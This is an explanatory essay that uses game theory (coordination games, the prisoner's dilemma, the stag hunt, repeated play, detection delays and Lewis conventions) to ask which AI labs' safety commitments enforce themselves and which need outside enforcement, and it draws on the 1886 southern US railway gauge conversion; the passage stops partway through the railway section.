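# Which AI safety commitments enforce themselves and which need outside enforcement

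## How incentives decide whether a promise needs an enforcer

AI safety commitments are promises that AI companies make about how they will test, guard, disclose and release their models. The promises with the most at stake come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers have promised, at one time or another, to:

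- publish a safety policy, a document saying how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches stated danger levels;
- share warnings about threats and incidents with rivals and governments;
- admit outside evaluators to examine their models;
- secure their models against theft;
- slow down or pause development when the risk grows too high.

Some safety promises are self-enforcing because each company has reason to keep them if the others do. Others need outside enforcement, meaning a penalty or reward from a government, court, insurer or customer that makes keeping the promise in the company's interest. The difference matters when deciding whether to rely on a promise, because many carry no penalty. For example, the accord that the White House announced in 2026 commits AI labs to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties, as *Prizes, Shared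 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to tell which commitments enforce themselves and which need outside enforcement. A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a party, counting everything that party cares about, such as revenue, reputation, the risk of a disaster and conscience. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per party, from which no party can raise its payoff by changing its choice alone. A promise can enforce itself if keeping it is a Nash equilibrium, but otherwise at least one party has a reason to break it.

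### Choosing a common test

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a new model nearly ready and must decide whether to delay it for more safety testing. First, they face the easier decision of whether to use test X or test Y, which are equally good. If both labs pick the same test, they can read each other's results and split the cost of improving it, which is worth 5 to each. If they pick different tests, neither gets anything. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

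| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what the others do. It has two equilibria: both labs use X, or both use Y. Once each lab expects the other to use X, a lab that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 5 to 0, so the agreement needs no enforcer. The philosopher David Lewis used games like this one to define a convention as a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to match them.

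Things get more awkward if A has already built its tools around X, and B around Y.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Now the labs are in conflicted coordination (the "battle of the sexes" in textbooks). Both want one shared test, but each prefers a different one. They may bargain for a long time and still fail to agree. But if they settle on X, B gets 4 by staying and nothing by leaving. A mediator or a coin toss could help them choose, but neither lab needs policing afterwards.

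### Delaying the model

The delay itself is harder to sustain. Suppose each lab gets 8 if both wait, since the models are safer and neither lab has fallen behind, and each gets 4 if both race. If only one lab waits, it gets 1 and the lab that races gets 10.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 4 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited.

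This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners. To defect is to break or drop a practice that the others are keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, which are, from highest to lowest, the temptation to defect alone (10 here), the reward for joint cooperation (8), the punishment for joint defection (4), and what the lone cooperator gets (1).

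If the two labs promise each other to wait, their payoffs stay the same. A lab that believes the other's promise can expect 10 from racing and only 8 from waiting, so the promise needs either an enforcer or a change in the payoffs.

The payoff of 10 for racing alone would come from the advantages of arriving first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual ones: a better product that rivals cannot copy quickly, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. It also acknowledges that these advantages may be weak or absent in AI, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Suppose, then, that racing alone brings 7 rather than 10 and nothing else changes.

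| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 1, 7 |
| A races | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A now does better by waiting too, with a payoff of 8 instead of 7. If B races, A still does better by racing, with 4 instead of 1. There are two equilibria, both waiting and both racing, and both labs prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's remark about hunters who will catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off after a hare. Each lab is better off keeping the promise if the other keeps it and worse off if the other does not, so whether they keep it depends on whether they trust each other.

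How much trust? Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will wait. Waiting is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Waiting is at least as good when

7*p* + 1 ≥ 3*p* + 4, that is, when *p* ≥ 3/4.

A lab that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance of it waiting at one half, falls short of that threshold. It gets 4.5 on average from waiting and 5.5 from racing, so it will race. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) analyzes a hunt with different payoffs but the same threshold of 75 percent. It shows that in a large population where people drift towards whichever strategy is doing better, cooperation takes over if more than three quarters start out cooperating and collapses if fewer do. Experimental results are a little more encouraging than this arithmetic. Skyrms reports a series of experiments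 in which hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round, despite the risk. Over repeated rounds with changing partners, though, the groups ended up all cooperating or all defecting, depending on where they started.

How much trust a company needs before it cooperates depends on the payoffs. Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, name five things that make a company more likely to cooperate. One is greater trust, the *p* above. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a higher payoff when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for the company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for the company that defects alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. If the payoff for cooperating alone rises from 1 to 3, perhaps because some customers prefer the more careful lab, the required trust falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Market pressure, liability law and regulation all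 change these payoffs. Askell and her co-authors argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race each other to the bottom on safety because these pressures already make unsafe products expensive for them.

So the game between companies may be a stag hunt only because there is an enforcer in the background. The effect of a penalty also depends on which labs it falls on. Subtracting 3 from a lab's payoff only when it races alone gives the stag hunt above, where the labs still need to trust each other, whereas a large enough fine on every lab that races makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does.

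Which game a promise belongs to depends on the payoffs, not just the promise's subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with the two coordination games. These pairings are a sensible first guess, but the payoffs in a particular case can overturn them. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones (2 each against 1 each). A single round is therefore not a dilemma, since neither player would prefer the safe outcome. The dilemma appears only over the race as a whole, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who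 are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better for both once the risk passes about 13 percent. Real AI development has no specified payoffs, and researchers disagree about which game it resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, while others see a stag hunt.

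### When the labs meet again

Two labs that release models year after year are playing a repeated game. If A races on one release, B can race on the next, and that prospect may be enough to make A keep its promise even where racing alone has a payoff of 10.

In the harshest version of the threat, which game theorists call a grim trigger, each lab waits as long as the other has always waited, and races permanently after the first breach. The calculation requires a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff in the next round counts today. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ stands for impatience or for the probability that there will be a next round.

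Keeping the promise for good is worth 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + …, which sums to 8/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 10 now and 4 in every later round, or 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and keeping the promise is at least as good when

8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 4δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

A lab will wait without a regulator if it gives the next round at least a third of the weight it gives this one. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves the general rule with machine-checked proofs. If δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one, the one-round gain from cheating (here 10 − 8 = 2), multiplied by 1 − δ, must not exceed the per-round loss when cooperation ends (here 8 − 4 = 4), multiplied by δ. Dasdan also proves that if δ is below 1/3, no scheme of credible threats between these two labs can keep them both waiting permanently.

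Tit for tat relies on a milder threat. A lab waits in the first round and then copies the other lab's previous move. With these payoffs, neither lab has a reason to break the arrangement at the same δ of 1/3 or above, and cooperation can survive an accidental breach if one lab chooses not to retaliate.

Repetition does less than it may seem to, however. Skyrms shows that it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and leaves the problem of trust in place. The two labs illustrate this well. Let δ be 0.6, and let each lab choose once between the grim trigger and racing in every round. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives:

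| | B uses the trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the trigger | 20, 20 | 7, 16 |
| A always races | 16, 7 | 10, 10 |

Cooperation and permanent racing are now both equilibria. A lab should offer to wait only if it thinks there is at least a 3/7 chance (about 43 percent) that its rival will reciprocate. That threshold is lower than 3/4, but a lab convinced that its rival will race no matter what should still race.

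If both labs know which round is the last, both will race in it because there is no later round in which to punish them. Since they will race in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment no longer deters them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people seldom reason that far ahead, and companies rarely know which round will be the last. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make development more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. A company that believes the next system will decide the contest has little reason to worry about what its rivals do afterwards.

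### What slow detection does

So far B has found out about A's breach straight away. Suppose A can race in secret for *k* rounds before B notices. A then collects 10 in each of those rounds and 4 in each round after that, and the condition for waiting becomes

δ^*k* ≥ 1/3.

| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | Smallest δ that sustains waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
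| 12 | 0.91 |

A company has reason to keep its promise only if the day its cheating would be discovered counts for at least a third as much as today. For a company that discounts money at 10 percent a year, even a secret that lasted ten years would not make cheating worthwhile. The requirement is harder to meet if the company doubts that the race will last. If it sees a one-half chance that the contest will still be open a year from now, the promise holds only if cheating would be discovered within about nineteen months. If racing alone is also worth 20 instead of 10, that limit drops to about five months. In general, δ^*k* must be at least the gain from cheating for one round divided by the gap between racing alone and racing together, which is 2/6 with the original payoffs and 12/16 with the larger prize. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the prize is large and the companies think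 the race will be short.

A breach may also go undetected. If B has only a one-in-four chance of catching each round of cheating, the necessary δ under Dasdan's rule rises from 1/3 to 2/3. With a one-in-ten chance, it rises to 5/6. The rule assumes there are no false alarms, which would make the problem worse by triggering the punishment when nobody has cheated.

The same pattern appears in a much richer model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a common disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. A firm that cheats builds up a lead, a lasting benefit that the two-lab table leaves out. If the danger is low, no arrangement keeps both firms at the safe pace. If it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however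 long their progress stays hidden. In between, they can sustain the safe pace only if hidden progress becomes visible within a certain time. Racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay, so visibility makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

These thresholds come from assumed payoffs. Nobody has measured how patient AI companies are in this sense or how often they would catch one another, as Dasdan acknowledges for the AI case. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than the figures. Slower or less reliable detection of violations always makes the promise harder to sustain, so monitoring can sometimes achieve what people expect from penalties.

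### More than two labs

Most of this gets harder with more companies, starting with trust. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, whereas a thousand people hardly could. Suppose that in the stag hunt, with its threshold of 3/4, a single racing lab spoils the benefit of waiting for everyone else. With two labs, each must be 75 percent sure that its rival will wait. With five labs, each must be 75 percent sure that all four rivals will wait, so if their decisions are independent, it must be about 93 percent sure of each. With ten labs, the figure for each rival rises to about 97 percent.

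The temptation to break a promise can also grow with the size of the group. If a company's breach does a fixed amount of total harm, spread evenly across the group, the company bears half of it in a group of two and a tenth in a group of ten, but keeps the whole private gain either way. Brennan and Brooks, cited in the Stanford entry, argue instead that in realistic examples the incentive to defect depends on how many others are cooperating, not on the size of the group. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs can lower the share of computing power that each puts into research, so more rivalry does not always make each company race harder. The total risk still rises in the cases the paper calibrates.

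Repeated play also becomes less reliable as the number of companies grows. The condition on δ has to hold for every company, so the least patient one, or the one with the most to gain from a sudden lead, can break the arrangement. Watching nine rivals takes more work than watching one. A lab that responds to one small cheat by racing also ends its cooperation with every lab that behaved well. Economists know the problem from cartels, which also have to hold together without a court to enforce the bargain. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, begins its list of relevant factors with the number of competitors.

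Some promises are less exposed to this problem because they don't need everyone to take part. If six companies out of ten are enough to produce the benefit, a few can refuse without preventing it, and the difficulty is then deciding which six will take part.

### Questions to ask of any commitment

Four questions follow from the two-lab game.

1. Does keeping the promise pay if the others keep it? If it does, the promise describes an equilibrium, and it can hold without a penalty once everyone expects it to. If it does not, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only repeated play or outside enforcement can save the promise.

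2. Does keeping it pay if the others do not? A company that gains either way would act as promised with or without an agreement. A company that gains only when the others join in needs assurance before it moves, and the more it stands to lose by moving alone, the more assurance it needs.

3. Can the others see a breach? This depends on the wording as well as on monitoring. Askell and colleagues point out that vague agreements leave no bright line between keeping and breaking them. They also quote a pledge that OpenAI made in 2018, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A rival would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken it, since the pledge leaves open what counts as close and who decides that a project is safety-conscious.

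4. How soon can the others respond? Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate with no government above them, made reciprocity depend on "recognition and control capabilities", roughly the means to spot a defection and to answer it. A developer that learns of a breach a year late, or that has no way to catch up once it knows, has recognition without control, and its threat to retaliate will not deter anyone.

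## Why conventions hold without an enforcer

In a coordination game with several equally good equilibria, people need a reason beyond the payoffs to expect one rather than another. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that they look for a focal point, an option that each person expects the others to pick because it stands out.

Schelling asked 42 people to call heads or tails and try to match a partner they could not talk to, and 36 of them called heads. He also asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they had no way to arrange it. Most answered noon at Grand Central Station. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, he explained that many of the people he asked in the 1950s were students from New England, where most colleges were single-sex. Couples often met in New York, and the trains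 all went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer when he asked them. A focal point therefore depends on what the group has in common.

Focal points can help people coordinate even when they prefer different outcomes. In another of Schelling's games, one player earned more if both called heads and the other earned more if both called tails. Of the 22 players who would do better with heads, 16 called heads, and so did 15 of the 22 who would do better with tails.

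An explicit agreement also makes one option stand out. This is enough in a coordination game, because once each party expects the others to choose that option, choosing it too is in its own interest.

### Lewis's definition

David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in his book *Convention* (1969). His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, concerns a group of people who keep facing the same kind of situation. A regular way of acting, R, is a convention among them if, each time:

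1. all of them follow R;
2. each of them expects the others to follow it;
3. their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer general conformity to some other way of acting, incompatible with R, provided that at least all but one conformed to that instead.

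All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Driving on the right fits every clause. Drivers keep right, expect others to, and share an interest in avoiding a crash. Each wants everyone to keep right if nearly everyone does, and each would have been just as happy to keep left if the others did. Common knowledge also prevents accidents caused by doubts about what other drivers believe. For example, if Ann knows that Ben keeps right but suspects that he takes her for a visitor who keeps left, she may expect him to swerve, and swerve herself.

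A driver who switches sides alone risks a collision, so drivers have a reason to keep to the convention even without an enforcer. Guala remarks in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* that almost nobody in Italy drives on the right because they fear sanctions. If everyone else moved to the left, an Italian driver would too, whatever the law required.

Clause 4 is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no driver wants to switch sides alone. Lewis also requires that each driver wants the others to keep right, so nobody has a reason to tempt others into a breach or to hide one. A driver who planned to move to the left would want everybody to know. Detecting breaches therefore hardly matters here, though it matters a great deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

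Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked Lewis's common knowledge condition, which seems stronger than stability requires. In models of "fictitious play", each player takes the frequencies of the others' past choices as the probabilities of their next ones and makes the best reply, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. If the players reach an equilibrium in which each would lose by switching alone, they stay in it.

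### What the definition leaves out

Suppose two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Joint cooperation fails clause 4 of Lewis's definition because a player whose partner cooperates would rather defect and get 3. Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium, but it also fails clause 4 because each player would prefer the other to cooperate. No way of acting in this game can therefore be a convention in Lewis's sense.

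The economist Robert Sugden thinks this puts the boundary in the wrong place. He gives the example of two academics who swap houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but they may both come to look after the house they borrow, because if one left a mess this year, the other would do the same in return. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf therefore define convention without clause 4.

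Whether the house swap counts as a convention is partly a matter of taste, but it holds for a different reason than the rule of the road does. Drivers would keep right even if nobody ever retaliated. The academics rely on the threat of retaliation next summer, so their arrangement is vulnerable to damage that goes unnoticed for years and to a final exchange that both can foresee.

The stag hunt raises a different problem. A hunter who goes after hares does equally well whatever the others do, so he has no preference that they hunt hares too. Hare hunting therefore cannot be the alternative that clause 5 requires, and since there is no other alternative, stag hunting does not count as a convention. Seumas Miller finds this absurd and concludes that Lewis should not have required an alternative. Miller's correction does not affect enforcement, because clause 5 captures the idea that conventions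 are arbitrary but does not keep them going. A hunter will stay at his post if he expects the others to stay at theirs, whether or not clause 5 is met.

### Norms that change the payoffs

People do sometimes cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, and social norms are part of the explanation. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit divided norms by the kind of problem behind them:

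- Coordination norms select one of several arrangements that would suit everybody.
- Prisoner's-dilemma norms keep people cooperating where each would gain by defecting.
- Norms of partiality protect an unequal arrangement, such as a distribution of property, on behalf of those who benefit from it.

A coordination norm mainly needs people to know about it. A norm that solves a prisoner's dilemma has to work against every party's interests, and a norm of partiality has to work against those of the disadvantaged party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) accordingly describes Ullmann-Margalit's solution to the prisoner's dilemma as norms backed by sanctions. It also quotes her view that the norm that solves such a problem "is generated by it", which is the weaker part of her theory. As the entry points out, a norm's usefulness does not explain how it arose, and many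 harmful norms survive.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and later writings, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a fuller account of how a norm can work. A norm lowers the payoff for defecting on someone who cooperates, which turns the dilemma into a different game. Guala illustrates this with the payoffs used above. The table shows what one player gets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
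|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no norm | 3 | 1 |
| Defect, with the norm | 0 | 1 |

The penalty may be guilt or shame at letting a partner down, or it may come from other people, as a reproach or a refusal to do business. Here it is 3, but any penalty above 1 would make cooperation the best reply to cooperation. Joint defection is still an equilibrium too, so the players have to trust each other to cooperate. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 1 − *p*, so a player should cooperate only if *p* is at least 1/3.

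Bicchieri says that people follow a norm only if they believe that others will follow it (she calls this an empirical expectation) and that others think it *ought* to be followed (a normative expectation). Someone who privately approves of a norm may still ignore it if either belief is missing. Sanctions sometimes back up the normative expectation, but a convention needs only the empirical one.

These beliefs can be badly wrong. In a 1972 study by Robyn Dawes, every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. People can also respect a norm but avoid the situations where it applies. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik of East Africa hunted alone so they wouldn't have to share their catch. A norm can therefore replace an official penalty only if people are confident that others will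 comply and will care, and if the situations where it applies are hard to avoid.

### Whether conventions carry obligations

On Lewis's account, the expectations behind a convention are about what people *will* do, and the definition contains no "ought". The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks this misses something essential. She imagines a community where everybody takes tea at four and everybody knows it. When Sally invites Charles to tea at five, he is a little surprised but sees nothing improper in it. Gilbert would not call this community's practice a convention. In her view, a convention is a principle that people have jointly accepted and that no member can drop alone. This would explain why people who break conventions feel they owe the others an excuse.

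Lewis had anticipated the complaint, arguing that people have reason to conform to an established convention because doing so serves both their own preferences and those of others who reasonably expect it. Other things being equal, he thought, people ought to do what serves both, and those who don't can expect reproach and distrust. Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions *tend* to become norms, since a group of rational people could follow a Lewis convention without regarding it as binding. In 2008, she granted that Lewis's theory may fit some social phenomena well, but said it overlooks important ones that hers covers.

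If conventions carry an obligation of their own, they might survive for a while after it becomes profitable to break them. Guala tested this with groups of three. Each player chose a red or a blue button and earned 10 tokens if all three matched. The groups played ten rounds, after which the players would never meet again. Most groups quickly settled on a color. Before the last round, one player learned privately that the payoffs had changed. All three would now earn 200 tokens if that player stuck to the group's color, but breaking with it would earn that player 300 and leave the other two with nothing.

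Only 29 percent broke the convention. Guala then gave other players the same choice in a single round, after two strangers had picked a color, with no shared history. This time 68 percent took the 300. He concludes that playing together creates pressure to conform, and that this pressure comes from neither self-interest nor general norms of fairness and altruism, which should have applied equally in both versions. Habit is a less likely explanation, because when a related experiment repeated the tempting round four times, the number of people who conformed did not change significantly.

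*Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms* (Valkovic, 2018) defends a position close to Lewis's: conventions get their force from rationality and from independent moral norms, and it is unclear what a third source could be. Guala's results are consistent with this view. After nine rounds, the other two players had good grounds for relying on the third, and Lewis's second reason already covers letting down people who reasonably expect conformity. A history of play might strengthen that ordinary moral reason without creating a new kind of obligation.

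Shared history cut the rate of defection by more than half, but nearly three in ten players in the laboratory game still defected at the others' expense to gain only 50 percent more. Guala expects the pressure to conform to be stronger among people who know each other, but the experiment did not test that, or what happens when much more is at stake.

### Settling on a bad standard

Even if nobody is tempted to cheat, a group can coordinate on something that all its members dislike. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied this with a game in which each player chooses an "effort" from 1 to 7. A player's payoff in cents was

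20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort) + 60.

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, because going one level higher alone costs 10 cents and gains nothing, while going one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. All the players agree that it is best for everyone to choose 7, so this is a stag hunt with seven options.

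Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played the game without talking, and after each round they learned the lowest choice. First-round choices varied widely. After the third round, the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups and stayed there. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72 percent of the players had reached the lowest effort by the tenth round.

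The players understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 percent chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent were choosing it by the fifth round. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 percent were choosing 1, even though they had just seen that they could all do better.

Pairs did much better. Of the 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the highest effort level. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner mattered as well as the small group size.

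Coordination is harder for larger groups here, as in any stag hunt where one defector spoils the result. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else does too. A player in a pair therefore needs to be 50 percent sure of one partner, while a player in a group of fifteen needs to be about 95 percent sure of each of the others, assuming that they choose independently.

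Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from this and later experiments with similar games. The percentages are the share of groups whose lowest choice in the fifth round was 7 or 1.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
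| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Even groups of three rarely reach the best outcome. However, this game is particularly harsh, because a single low choice spoils the result for everybody. Crawford describes a companion set of experiments in which groups of nine earned more when the group's *median* choice was higher, so one person's low choice could not spoil the result. With minor exceptions, these groups converged on their first-round median rather than sliding to the bottom, so the standard they kept depended on how they happened to start.

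According to Weber, letting players talk does not reliably help large groups in the harsher game, and building the group gradually works better. None of the five groups that began with twelve members got their lowest choice above 1. Weber then started with pairs and added newcomers until there were twelve players. Several groups kept a higher standard, some of them the highest, when the newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, but every group ended up at 1 when they hadn't.

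Lewis's theory, then, justifies leaving a practice unpoliced if it is already established and anyone who dropped it alone would lose. It gives no reason to think that the practice is good, or that a better one would replace it without help. In a coordination game, that help can be a clear announcement, a small group that goes first or a payment towards the cost of switching, and it can stop once people have switched. A long record of compliance doesn't guarantee that a convention will last either. Guala notes that even minor changes in payoffs can upset conventions. People may have kept to one for years because nobody could gain by breaking it, and if that changes, an enforcer may become necessary.

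## Railway gauge and internet protocols

American railroads came to share one track width, or gauge, with little help from the law. Gauge is the distance between the inner faces of the two rails. Railroads with the same gauge can run their cars over one another's lines, but where two gauges meet, workers have to unload the freight or lift each car and change its wheels. The eastern half of the continent had nine gauge regions by the mid-1860s, according to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (2000).

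Nobody planned the differences in gauge. Many early engineers copied the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in England, which used 4 feet 8.5 inches. Others copied only its approximate size, and some chose 5 feet partly because it was a round number. Much of Ohio ended up with 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of one early line reportedly liked the whistle on a locomotive left over from a canceled order, so they bought the locomotive and built their track to fit it. Few people expected these local lines to meet, but an unsigned commentary in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned in 1832 of "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays".

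Some later incompatibility was deliberate. The New York and Erie Railroad chose a 6-foot gauge partly to stop lines in neighbouring states from taking its traffic. Promoters in Portland, Maine, welcomed an unusual gauge because it made it harder for Canadian goods to go to Boston instead.

Puffert measures the result by the average share of the continent's track that a train could reach without a change of gauge. If the regions have shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, this average is *s*₁² + *s*₂² + …, because a fraction *s*₁ of starting points can reach a fraction *s*₁ of the network. The average rose from 18 percent in 1865 to 68 percent in 1885 and 90 percent in 1890.

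This index reflects a network effect, in which each user of a standard gains when others adopt it. When two regions adopt the same gauge, the smaller one gains more per mile. If one region has 15 percent of the track and the other has 80 percent, joining them raises the share of the network that a line can reach from 15 to 95 percent in the small region, but only from 80 to 95 percent in the large one. The small region therefore has a stronger reason to pay for the conversion, and in North America the smaller regions did most of the converting.

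### Two days in 1886

By the early 1880s, most railroads in the American South used a gauge of 5 feet, while nearly all others in the country used 4 feet 8.5 inches. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, cites one southern line that spent $33,355 in 1885 on hoists and staff to move cars between the two gauges. That was 21 percent of the company's net income, and it didn't include the cost of delays and lost business.

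The lines with the most to gain converted first. The Illinois Central converted its 548-mile route to New Orleans in 1881, a connecting line followed in 1882, and the Mobile and Ohio converted in 1885. These changes created new breaks of gauge inside the South and put the remaining 5-foot lines at a disadvantage. In July 1885 the managers of the major southern railroads agreed to convert together the following year, and in February 1886 they settled the dates and details.

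Southern railroads stopped their trains on the evening of May 30, 1886. Over the next two days, crews pulled the spikes on about 13,000 miles of track, moved one rail three inches inwards and spiked it down again. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886*, an account reproduced by Chest of Books, describes how one company converted about 200 miles of track one week in advance and brought in men from its other divisions to learn the work. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, which matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's and was close enough to 4 feet 8.5 inches for cars to run on both. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. Gross puts the cost at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in 2019 money. Puffert cites an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment, which would bring the total to nearly $2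 million.

Gross explains the conversion with a model of two railroads, one starting at the border of the South and the other continuing into the interior. If the border railroad converts alone, the break in gauge moves to the junction between the two. The border railroad saves some money on its local freight, but not enough to cover the cost of converting. If the interior railroad converts alone, it adds a second break. If both convert, no break remains. The payoffs below are invented, but they satisfy Gross's conditions and include the cost of converting. The border railroad's payoff comes first.

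| | Interior railroad converts | Interior railroad keeps 5 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Border railroad converts | 3, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Border railroad keeps 5 feet | −1, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt because converting together and not converting are both equilibria, and both railroads prefer to convert together. The border railroad should convert if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that the interior railroad will. The interior railroad needs at least a two-thirds chance that the border railroad will convert, since it loses 4 if it converts alone. A public date for the work gave both kinds of railroad that assurance. Afterwards, a company that went back to 5 feet would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so nobody had to inspect the track.

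Many of the same companies also belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel founded in 1875 to keep freight rates up. This agreement did need enforcement, because any member could win business by undercutting the others, which made it a prisoner's dilemma. At first, members who carried more than their quota had to hand over the extra revenue afterwards, and some refused. The cartel then collected 20 percent of each member's revenue in advance, posted agents at stations, audited the accounts, and answered price cuts with ruinous cuts of its own. After these changes, the agreement held for years.

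Gross thinks the cartel helped make the gauge conversion possible. It gave the managers a place to meet, and its fixed rates let the railroads keep what they saved. With price competition, Gross argues, they would have passed the savings on to customers and never recovered the cost. Cartel records for 52 routes fit this account. On the shorter routes, the railroads' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent at the expense of steamships, but freight rates barely changed, and total traffic grew no faster than on the longer routes. Railroads elsewhere had converted without this cartel, however, and Gross accepts that the South might eventually have done so too. The cartel probably explains the speed and scale of the conversion more than the fact that it happened.

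### Waiting for someone else to move

Converting to a common gauge took a long time partly because it wasn't always profitable. Long-distance rail traffic was light at first, and unbridged rivers separated some of the networks anyway. Hoists and extra rails later made the breaks in gauge easier to tolerate. But companies can also stay with a worse standard even when all of them would gain by switching.

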